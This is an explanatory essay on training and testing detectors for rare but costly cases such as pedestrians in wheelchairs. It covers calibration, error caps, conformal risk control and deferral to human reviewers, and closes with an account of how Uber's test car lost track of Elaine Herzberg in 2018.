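Suppose a training set has 10 pictures of wheelchair users, each with a weight of 1,000, and 10,000 pictures of empty road, each with a weight of 1. Statisticians use the effective sample size to work out how many equally weighted examples would give an equally reliable average:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The formula comes from survey research, where some respondents are weighted more heavily than others. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on learning from small and unbalanced datasets, applies it to training. Here the weights add up to 20,000 and their squares to 10,010,000, so the effective sample size is about 40. The ten pictures carry half the total weight, so their quirks dominate the average.

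| Weight on each wheelchair picture | Share of total weight on the ten pictures | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,010 |
| 100 | 9% | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 10 |

Networks usually train on small batches of pictures, which makes the noise easy to see. About 90% of random batches of 100 from this set contain no wheelchair user. When a batch contains one, that picture counts about ten times as much as the other 99 together. Training then changes the network's settings sharply to fit whatever that picture shows, including irrelevant details such as a lamp post behind the wheelchair.

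Labelling mistakes also become more damaging. If one of the ten pictures really shows a pushchair, it carries as much weight as 1,000 pictures of empty road. Mistakes in the common class can do even more harm. If labellers wrongly tag one empty road in 1,000 as a wheelchair user, there are ten false examples alongside the ten real ones, and half the weight given to "wheelchair user" goes to pictures of empty road.

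With equal weights, the effective sample size of 10,010 overstates the information in the data, because nearly all the pictures show the same thing. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that, for a simple statistical model, the information in such data grows with the number of positives, not with the total. Halving the uncertainty in the model's settings would take 40 pictures of wheelchair users instead of 10, while another million pictures of empty road would make almost no difference. Engineers can delete most of the negatives with little loss of precision, as long as those left still far outnumber the positives, but copying the positives can make the estimates worse.

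With even fewer positives, a model may have nothing to learn from. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated a million cases with only two positives, then drew 1,000 random resamples from them. The standard method produced no estimate in 110 of the resamples. This is roughly the expected number, since a resample of a million cases has about a 14% chance of including neither positive.

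These results apply to simple models trained from scratch. A large network that has already learned what people look like may need fewer examples to recognise someone in a wheelchair. But that advantage comes from the other pictures it was trained on, and a higher penalty for errors doesn't add to it.

### Proving that misses are rare

Rare cases make testing difficult too. If a detector misses a fraction p of the people it encounters, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n encounters with no misses, an engineer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3 ÷ n.

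In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 3%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, a car maker needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If there is one miss, it needs about 47,000.

The encounters also have to be independent. A camera may record hundreds of images of one pedestrian in 20 seconds, but they count as one encounter. And somebody has to find out about the misses, because a car's own records won't include a person its detector missed.

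### Probabilities near one in a million

If missing a person is a million times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person is above about one in a million. It should brake at a true probability of one in 100,000 and drive on at one in 10 million, although both round to zero on most displays. By the rule of three, an engineer would need to check 3 million low-scoring images and find no people in them to show that such images contain people less than once in a million.

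Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is almost unaffected by errors on very rare cases. It sorts predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. If one image in a million shows a person, a detector that always reported a probability of zero would miss every person and still have an error of only 0.000001, where zero is perfect.

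Most research on calibration for rare classes has looked at rebalancing the training data by copying, deleting or inventing examples. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of rebalancing on ten medical prediction tasks with data from 605,842 patients. None improved the models' ranking of patients by risk, and all three made the predicted risks less accurate, raising the average squared error by between 0.029 and 0.080.

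Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found the most extreme damage on a dataset with only 34 positives among 2,417 cases. Deleting negatives until the classes were equal raised the expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the loss of data, because a model trained on a random balanced sample of the same size, about 50 cases, did equally badly. But that sample was also half positive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing data from the effect of balancing the classes. An error of 0.395 would result if the models gave an average probability of about 41% when only 1.4% of cases were positive. They probably had too few examples to tell the classes apart and, having trained on an even split, guessed near 50%.

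Class weights barely changed calibration in Liu's tests, raising the average error from 0.052 to 0.058. This may be because the models, which were collections of decision trees, could fit most of their training cases closely. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of class weights also fades in neural networks under that condition. Recalibrating on separate data corrected the calibration errors caused by one method of creating artificial examples. However, Andersen and colleagues describe simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always work.

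Leaving the data alone may cause the opposite error, giving rare cases probabilities that are too low. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites work by Wallace and Dahabreh showing that models tend to make this error even when overall calibration looks good. Part of this is unavoidable, since even a calibrated detector gives a wheelchair user a low probability if it can't distinguish the person from a shadow.

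None of this research covers outcomes nearly as rare as one in a million. The rarest outcome in Andersen and colleagues' data occurred in 1.85% of cases, and Liu's rarest in 1.4%. Many researchers also don't check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular way to create artificial examples of rare classes, found no calibration measure in any of its 71 experimental studies. There is therefore very little evidence for using a million-to-one cost ratio as a precise braking rule, even if the ratio is morally right.

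### One real case in 10 million clips

Suppose one video clip in 10 million from a fleet of cars shows a person lying in the road. An excellent detector might find 99% of such cases and sound one false alarm per 100,000 clips. In 10 million clips, it would sound about 100 false alarms and find 0.99 real cases on average, so about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million.

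Whether this detector is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm makes a car brake hard, the detector is worth having only if a miss is more than about 101 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely for a person lying in the road, but less so when an alarm sends armed police into a school, a case discussed in a later section. If an alarm only flags a clip for a person to review, the detector is well worth having, because the person can watch 101 clips instead of 10 million. Car companies can use detectors this way to find training examples.

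### Searching and collecting

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company, searched records of millions of miles of driving for unusual scenes. Its engineers combined hand-written rules with AI models that interpret images and text. They sorted the records into 11 categories, including cyclists, construction zones and objects such as furniture in the road. The rules used labels that other software had already added to the records, so the search could easily miss a person whom that software had overlooked.

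A search can also look for anything unusual. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) used a network's learned features to estimate how rare each object was, then selected rare ones for further training. Performance on rare objects rose by 31%. This helps with objects nobody thought to name, although an unusual object is not necessarily dangerous.

Searching for a named object can fail badly. On *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding rare things in driving images, scores ranged from 22 to 61 for traffic cones but only from 0.4 to 2.3 for shopping trolleys.

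When a search finds too little, researchers can film their own examples. *MicroVision* (2026) contains more than 8,000 pictures taken around pavements and cycle paths, with separate labels for people riding e-scooters or similar vehicles and for parked ones. Dangerous events are much harder to film. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), which presents a collection of recorded traffic accidents, notes that accidents are difficult to stage and risk people's lives.

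For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) staged safer scenes, filming volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park. They labelled about 28,000 images and trained seven detectors on most of them. The best detector's average precision was 72% for people propelling their own wheelchairs. For cane users, the seven detectors scored between 5% and 14%, mostly because they confused cane users with pedestrians without canes. This confusion would make little difference in a car that stops for both, but a crossing signal that gives slower walkers more time could fail to give it to cane users.

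All the volunteers were graduate students who did not normally use these aids, and the team filmed them on a single day. The researchers also tested software that uses the detectors' output to follow each person from frame to frame. For cane users, its best score was above 60% on a recording that had most of its frames in the training data, but below 10% on a recording that had none. The camera position also differed between the recordings, which may explain part of the gap. Still, results from the same car park on the same day may be a poor guide to how well a detector would work for real cane users in another city.

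### Generated examples

Engineers can also create images of rare objects with simulators or generative AI. *SynthDrive* (2025) added about 60,000 simulated warning tripods and A-frame signs to a set of real driving images. Average precision on rare categories rose by 3.5% and average recall by 4.0%. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) reports larger gains for rare traffic signs, with scores 1.23 to 7.4 times those from real data alone and no loss of performance on common signs. Traffic signs are an easy case, though, because they have fixed designs and don't move.

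Comparisons of this kind can mislead if the network with generated data also trains for longer. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier researchers had trained networks on generated data and then again on real data, which doubled the number of passes, while the comparison network got only the usual number. They trained a network for twice as long on 28,130 real samples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and no generated data. It reached a mean average precision of 38.4, while networks that used data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

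Zeng and colleagues then inserted computer models of objects into existing videos and used a generator to make the result look real. Adding just 420 of these samples raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 with normal training, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 with double training, a gain that could be chance. At a higher image resolution, the gain was 4.6 points with normal training and 1.4 with double or triple training. So the generated data probably helped, but much less than a comparison with unequal training suggests. Most of the improvement at the higher resolution came from buses, trucks and construction vehicles, not from people.

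Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, tested smaller datasets. They took 200 real images from each of six collections, ranging from cotton plants to road traffic, and had an image generator redraw some of the objects in them. They added 50, 100 or 200 of the altered images, choosing the best number for each collection using separate validation images. On the final test, mean average precision rose in four collections and fell in two, with an average gain of 3 points. It rose most for brain scans, from 21.4 to 31.6, and fell for road traffic, from 44.8 to 42.0. Standard measures of image quality poorly predicted which additions would help, so engineers can't simply pick the most realistic images.

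Generated examples can also act as a hidden class weight, because they make the rare class more common in training. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) found that recall for a rare defect kept rising as the researchers added generated images, reaching 66% with 20 times the original number, but overall performance was best at four times. An engineer could get a similar trade-off without generating any images by lowering the decision threshold. A fair test of generated data would therefore check whether it helps the classifier find more real cases at the same rate of false alarms.

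### Focal loss

Another approach changes the loss so that the network concentrates on examples it finds difficult. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced the best-known version, for detectors that check a huge number of places in each image, nearly all of them background. The loss on one example is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the loss favours difficult examples. When γ is 0, this is the ordinary logarithmic loss.

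An image might contain 100,000 patches of background, each of which the network labels correctly with 99% confidence, and one person, whose correct label it gives a probability of only 10%. With the ordinary loss, the background contributes about 1,005 and the person 2.3, or 0.2% of the total. With γ at 2, the background contributes 0.1 and the person 1.87, or 95%, so reducing the loss now depends mostly on improving the prediction for the person.

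However, the difficulty of an example is a poor measure of the harm that misclassifying it would cause. A shopping trolley may be harder to recognise than a child, and focal loss would then give it more weight. A mislabelled picture can be the hardest example, because the network is penalised for classifying it correctly. *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (2023) therefore recommends large weights on difficult examples only when the training data are not very noisy.

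Focal loss also distorts probabilities. With two classes and γ at 2, an ideal network that minimises it outputs about 15% when the true probability is 1%, and about 0.7% when the true probability is one in a million. If an engineer applied a threshold of 0.01% directly to these outputs, the car would brake for anything with a true probability above about three in a trillion, so in practice it would never move. A fixed formula can convert an ideal network's outputs back into true probabilities, but a real network would need recalibrating on data that include the rare cases, which the engineer lacks.

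### When the road differs from the training set

Common things can also look different from the pictures a detector was trained on. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate doesn't cover changes in appearance.

Reflective clothing may be an example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Automotive Dive reports that reflective strips, which help human drivers see pedestrians at night, made some of the systems less effective. AASHTO Journal reports that in night tests by AAA, the American motoring association, cars avoided hitting a pedestrian 60% of the time in 2025, up from none in 2019. But the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

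Neither report establishes the cause. The training data may have included too few pictures of people in reflective clothing, or the bright strips may have interfered with the sensors. More training pictures would help with the first problem but perhaps not the second. In either case, roadside workers who follow safety advice by wearing reflective clothing could be at greater risk from some cars.

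### Groups that an average hides

A detector can have a low average miss rate and still fail a small group. If it misses 50% of wheelchair users, who make up one pedestrian in 1,000, and 1% of all other pedestrians, its overall miss rate is about 1.05%.

Large groups can have higher miss rates too. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of them on average. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind, and people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart. People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car, so they are among the most dangerous to miss. Both gaps remained among people who appeared large in the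 image.

Rarity doesn't obviously explain the gaps. In these photographs, side views were slightly more common than back views. Straight arms were three times as common as bent ones, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms more often. The detectors had trained on other collections, where the proportions may have differed, but these results are a reason not to assume that more pictures of a group will be enough to close the gap. The choice of detector made a large difference. The best one missed 5.6% of people overall, and its gap between side and back views was only 2.5 points.

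Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that detectors miss children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and are less precise for people with darker skin in poor light. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which tested eight detectors on four sets of images, also found a significant bias against children and differences between men and women at night, but no overall difference by skin tone. The evidence that detectors perform worse on children is therefore more consistent than the evidence on skin tone, where any difference may depend on the lighting.

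A manufacturer that wants to show a low miss rate for a small group has to count encounters with that group separately. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a fleet would have to pass about 30 million pedestrians to meet 30,000 wheelchair users. Staged tests can supply some of those encounters sooner, preferably with people who use wheelchairs in daily life.

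## Should some errors be capped, or referred to a person, instead of weighted?

A cost matrix treats missing a person as equivalent to some number of needless stops. Some people reject any such exchange because they think no amount of convenience can justify overlooking someone in the road. Engineers can try to avoid the exchange by capping how often a detector misses people. A cap is easier to understand and enforce than a cost ratio, but it still implies one. Engineers can also have the detector refer doubtful cases to a person, but this works only if someone has time to review them.

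### An infinite cost

The German ethics commission's rule on protecting individuals comes close to the absolute view. The strict reading that Chan and colleagues mention would give infinite weight to the error of missing a person, so the system would detect people everywhere and the car would never move.

Infinite costs also don't work when either choice could kill someone. If braking might cause a fatal rear-end crash, braking and driving on both have infinite expected cost, so the formula cannot rank them.

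A defender of strict priority could instead compare the chances of killing someone, and use convenience only to break ties. Suppose a needless stop kills a following driver one time in a million, and hitting a pedestrian kills the pedestrian one time in five. The car should then brake if the probability of a pedestrian is above about 1 in 200,000, so it would not brake for everything. But when nobody is behind, the threshold returns to zero. Exact ties almost never happen, so convenience would almost never count.

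Another reply is that the priority applies only once there is a real conflict. The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), requires cars to accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people, but only in hazardous situations that the car cannot avoid. Somebody still has to decide how likely it must be that a person is present before a situation counts as hazardous. The commission also wants manufacturers to keep such situations from arising, for example by improving brakes and sensors or by restricting cars to places they can handle. Slower driving would help too, but it makes trips longer, so choosing the speed raises the same question as choosing the threshold.

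The commission accepts "technologically unavoidable residual risks" if automated driving does less harm overall than human driving. *What should AI see?* adds that a car that kept braking for nothing would be too impractical to introduce, and so could not reduce harm. The commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, reasoning that this lowers the risk to every road user equally. A threshold set in advance seems to qualify, since nobody knows whom it will save. However, detectors miss some groups more often than others, so the benefit may not be equal.

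Absolute bans make more sense where doing nothing is acceptable. Google's block on the label "gorilla" barely inconveniences users. An army that treated anyone whose status was in any doubt as a civilian could never use a probabilistic targeting system, and some people would welcome that. No one would welcome a car that never moves, so for cars the most workable form of strict priority is a limit on the risk to people that no gain in convenience can justify exceeding.

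### A cap on misses

In Neyman-Pearson classification, the engineer sets a limit, α, on the miss rate and then finds the detector with the fewest false alarms among those that stay within the limit.

Suppose a detector has three possible settings. These are its invented results on 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a person:

| Setting | Missed people | False alarms | Extra false alarms per miss avoided |
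|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 10 | 360 | – |
| Medium | 5 | 860 | 100 |
| Strict | 1 | 2,860 | 500 |

With a cap of 5%, the engineer should choose the medium setting. An engineer who used a cost matrix would make the same choice if a miss were between 100 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The cap therefore implies a cost ratio in that range, even though nobody wrote one down. With a continuous range of settings, the cap implies a single ratio.

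The general argument uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a standard device for turning a limit into a price. The engineer minimises

false-alarm rate + λ × (miss rate − α)

and chooses λ so that the best detector just meets the cap. Since α is fixed, this is a weighted sum of the two error rates. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use this link to solve problems with several caps, by searching for the costs that produce them. The two rates are shares of different totals, so converting λ into a cost per mistake also involves the base rate:

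implied cost ratio = λ × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

In the table, moving from medium to strict lowers the miss rate by 4 percentage points and raises the false-alarm rate by about 20, so λ is about 5. With a base rate of 1%, the formula multiplies λ by 99, which gives the table's 500.

On a quieter road where only 10 images in 10,000 contain a person, the same cap leads to the same setting, but the implied cost ratio rises to between about 1,000 and 5,000. The cap now implies that a miss is ten times as bad as on the busier road, although being hit by a car is no worse on a quiet road. A fixed cost ratio would allow a higher miss rate there, because finding each person requires more needless stops. People who think everyone deserves the same chance of being seen may prefer the cap, because it keeps the miss rate the same on both roads.

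A cap also gives engineers no reason to do better than the limit. If a new camera would reduce the misses from five to one but add 20 false alarms, an engineer who counted a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm would take the improvement, while an engineer who only had to meet the cap could ignore it. In fog, the cap protects people better than weighting does. It requires the detector to keep finding 95% of people however many false alarms that causes, and if those false alarms make the car undriveable, it should not be on the road.

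The main advantage of a cap is that people can understand and check it. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, explains that clinicians often fix the accuracy for one group of patients and maximise it for the other, because harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to quantify. Similarly, a regulator could require a car to detect 95% of people within its stopping distance, and an independent laboratory could test whether it passes without seeing the software. The German commission wants an independent body to review how manufacturers program their cars, and a cap would give that body a definite requirement to check. The body should also publish the cost ratio the cap implies, because a cap that sounds strict may treat a miss as only a few times as bad as a needless stop.

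### Staying under the cap

A detector that meets a cap in testing may still exceed it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. For each dataset they chose a threshold that kept the observed rate of the more serious error at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, because an observed rate right at the limit is as likely to be too low as too high.

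Their solution is to choose a stricter threshold using cases kept out of training, so that the chance of breaking the cap is at most δ. For a pedestrian detector, the strictest threshold available is the lowest score among the n people in those cases. The chance that the detector then still misses more than a share α of people is (1 − α)ⁿ. If α and δ are both 5%, the engineer needs at least 59 people. If the cap α is 0.1% instead, the engineer needs at least 2,995, in line with the rule of three.

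Training a detector to meet the cap creates a further bias. Huang studied simple classifiers that combine several medical measurements and are fitted to detect 95% of sick patients in the training data. On average, they detected less than 95% of new sick patients, because they were partly fitted to chance patterns in the training data. Huang's correction estimates this bias by repeatedly splitting the data in half, then moves the threshold to compensate.

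### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that works with any trained model and caps the average loss instead of only the miss rate. The loss could be, for example, the share of a tumour's pixels that the model misses. The engineer collects n new examples with known answers, called calibration examples, and tries out settings from the least cautious to the most cautious. The method picks the least cautious setting s for which

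(L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + Lₙ(s) + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(s) is the loss on example i, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. The extra B stands for the loss on the next case, which is unknown and could be as large as B. If the next case is the same kind of case as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most their average.

The proof requires the examples and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The loss must have an upper limit and never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The most cautious setting must also meet the target in every case. For example, braking for everything would meet it if the loss counted only missed people.

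For a loss of at most 1 and a target of 0.001, the formula requires at least 999 calibration examples (n), because 1 ÷ (n + 1) must be no more than 0.001 even if the model makes no mistakes. One complete miss among them raises the minimum to 1,999. With only 998 examples, no setting passes the test, so the method uses the most cautious one and the car brakes for everything, as it would if a miss had infinite weight.

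The method needs about a third as many people as Tong and colleagues' because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average loss over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a detector that exceeds the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on images of polyps in the gut, with a 10% target for the share of polyp pixels missed. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing in each of 1,000 random splits. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in a large share of the splits.

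This average can meet the target even when the error rate for a small group does not. To meet the same target for wheelchair users, the engineer would have to calibrate separately on at least 999 of them.

The guarantee does not cover a changed environment either. Examples from summer afternoons are not exchangeable with cases from winter nights. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to some data of this kind, but no method can allow for a change that nobody knows about.

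Conformal risk control also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. A loss that counts both misses and needless stops violates this assumption, because more caution reduces misses but increases needless stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such losses: the average may exceed the target, but by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows. For now, the method is better suited to capping misses than to balancing them against needless stops.

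### Declining to decide

A system that may decline to answer has a third option besides acting and not acting. The usual rule for when to decline is named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who published an analysis of it in 1970. The system should decline when every label has a higher expected loss than declining. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.1, the system should give a label only when it is at least 90% sure.

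The same reasoning works with unequal costs. Suppose, as in the earlier braking example, that a miss costs 99 and a needless stop costs 1, and that asking a person who always answers correctly costs 0.5:

| Probability of a person ahead | Drive on | Brake | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.198 | 0.998 | 0.5 | Drive on |
| 2% | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 70% | 69.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Brake |

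The car should ask whenever the probability is between about 0.5% and 50%. If asking carried a loss of more than 0.99, it would never be worthwhile, because the expected loss from the better of the other two choices is highest at a probability of 1%, where it is only 0.99.

A moving car rarely has time to refer a decision to a person. At 14 metres per second, it travels 42 metres in the three seconds someone takes to answer, which is further than Li and Yang's comfort-tuned car needed to stop. The German commission wanted manufacturers to make abrupt handovers to the driver almost unnecessary, and cars to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency. Declining to decide therefore usually means slowing down and looking again. If that carries a penalty of only 0.1 and settles the matter, it is the best choice at any probability from about 0.1% to 90%. But a second look often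 repeats the first mistake, because a detector that cannot recognise a person in reflective clothing may fail in every frame.

Reviewers can also run out of time. Suppose a system processes 10,000 images an hour and refers 2% of them to a reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each. The reviewer receives 200 images an hour but can handle only 120, so after three hours 240 are waiting, a delay of two hours. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this by varying the penalty for referring a case with the experts' workload. An operator that ignores the queue will refer too many images when reviewers are busy and too few when they are idle.

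The number of cases a system must refer depends on how well it can tell them apart. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, capped both kinds of error at once and let the classifier leave cases undecided. They tested this on records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. The classifier used each person's age, number of past offences and COMPAS score to predict whether they would have a new offence on record within two years.

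| Cap on both error rates | People left undecided |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

With errors capped at 20%, the classifier is close to useless, even though one wrong decision in five is a lenient standard when someone's freedom may depend on it. Part of the problem is the caution that the method adds to make sure the caps hold. Most of it probably comes from the data, since three facts about a person are weak predictors of what they will do. The undecided cases make this weakness easier to see than it would be in the error rate of a classifier that had to decide every case.

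The caps apply only to people who receive a decision. With a 25% cap, the classifier could still wrongly label a quarter of the people in this group who did not reoffend. Rava and Gang's guarantee holds if the base rate changes, but not if the recorded characteristics of reoffenders or non-reoffenders change.

### Uncertainty about the costs themselves

Asking a person can settle both what is in a picture and how bad a mistake would be. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines should be uncertain about what people want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists his three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what these are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and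 the Problem of Control* contrasts this with the "standard model", in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Training a classifier to minimise a fixed loss follows the standard model. A classifier built on Russell's principles would treat the entries in its cost matrix as estimates that could be wrong.

For a single forced choice, this changes nothing. Suppose a needless stop costs 1, and there is a 90% chance that a miss costs 9 and a 10% chance that it costs 909. The average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 909 = 99. If the probability of a person is p, the expected cost of driving on is 99p, exactly as if the cost were known to be 99, and the threshold is still 1%. (Averaging the two thresholds instead would give about 9%, which is far too high.)

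Uncertainty about the cost of a miss matters once the system can learn more before it acts. At a 2% probability of a person, a car that must choose now should brake, at an expected cost of 0.98. If it could first learn the true cost of a miss, it would drive on in the 90% of cases where that cost is 9, for an expected cost of 0.18, and brake in the rest. The average expected cost would fall to 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.26, so learning the true cost is worth up to 0.72 for this image alone. A system certain that the cost was 99 would assign no value to asking, because it would expect to brake whatever the answer.

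It also takes much less work to ask people how bad an error would be than to ask them what an image shows, because one answer about the error applies to every later case and the engineers can ask before the car goes on sale.

Waiting helps for the same reason. A photo app that does not know whether a label would be a harmless slip or a serious insult can leave the picture unlabelled until someone has decided which it is. If the app withholds the label and nothing more is learned, withholding is another row in the cost matrix, and the average costs determine whether it is the best option.

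Averaging is harder when the uncertainty is moral, because the result depends on the unit. The calculation above counted a needless stop as 1. If the engineer instead counts a miss as 1, a needless stop counts as either 1/9 or 1/909, the average is about 0.1, and the threshold becomes about 9% instead of 1%, even though the two moral views have not changed. Fixing the value of a needless stop seems more sensible for a car, since people know what a jolt and a delay are like and disagree mainly about how to value a life. But an engineer who is uncertain between the moral views still has to make that choice and defend it.

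Russell's third principle also leaves open whose behaviour the machine should learn from. A car that learned only from its owner would learn how much the owner minds needless stops and collisions, so it would again score errors from the owner's standpoint. Pedestrians have preferences too, but they rarely get a chance to correct the car.

### Learning when to ask

Chow's rule as applied above assumes that the person always answers correctly. Researchers on "learning to defer" drop that assumption and train a second component, the rejector, to predict when a person would do better than the classifier. According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the best rule is to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of asking. The classifier should therefore keep an uncertain case if the expert's expected loss is just as high.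 When several experts are available, the method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assigns the case to the classifier or expert most likely to be right.

A system that refers a case only when the reviewer is more likely to be right treats misses and false alarms as equally costly. Suppose a slow delivery robot has the same costs as the car, and its classifier gives a 3% probability that someone is in the way. A remote reviewer misses 2% of people and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes. The label "empty road" has a 97% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 95% chance, so a robot that compares accuracy will drive on without asking, at an expected cost of 2.97. Stopping would have an expected cost of 0.97. Asking would be best, at about 0.61, which is 0.5 for the referral plus 0.11 for the reviewer's expected mistakes. An engineer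 who adds referral to a system therefore still needs a cost matrix.

The reviewer's error rates can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the traditional approach assumes an expert's abilities stay the same. If the reviewer is tired and now misses 30% of people, the cost of asking the same question rises to about 1.44, and the robot should stop without asking. The robot may not notice the change, because a reviewer who overlooks someone reports an empty road, which looks the same as a correct report. The operator can check by regularly mixing in images whose answers it already knows.

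## What have automated vehicles shown about missed people and needless stops?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car relied on a person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Investigators have published the timing of both crashes to fractions of a second, so it is possible to trace how each car handled uncertainty and what its designers were trying to avoid.

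### How Uber's car lost track of Elaine Herzberg

The main source on the Tempe crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Besides cameras it had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This is how its software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

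| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
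| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software treated her as a stationary object that had just appeared. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

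Correctly labelling Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have saved her. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, and she was not. Away from crosswalks, it could predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks but had not written software to account for them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it. This differs from the problem with wheelchair users in an earlier section, which was too few examples.

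### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second, a design feature Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for a way around it, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Requiring an alarm to last a second filters out brief errors, much as raising the decision threshold would, but at 43 mph the car travels about 19 metres in that time.

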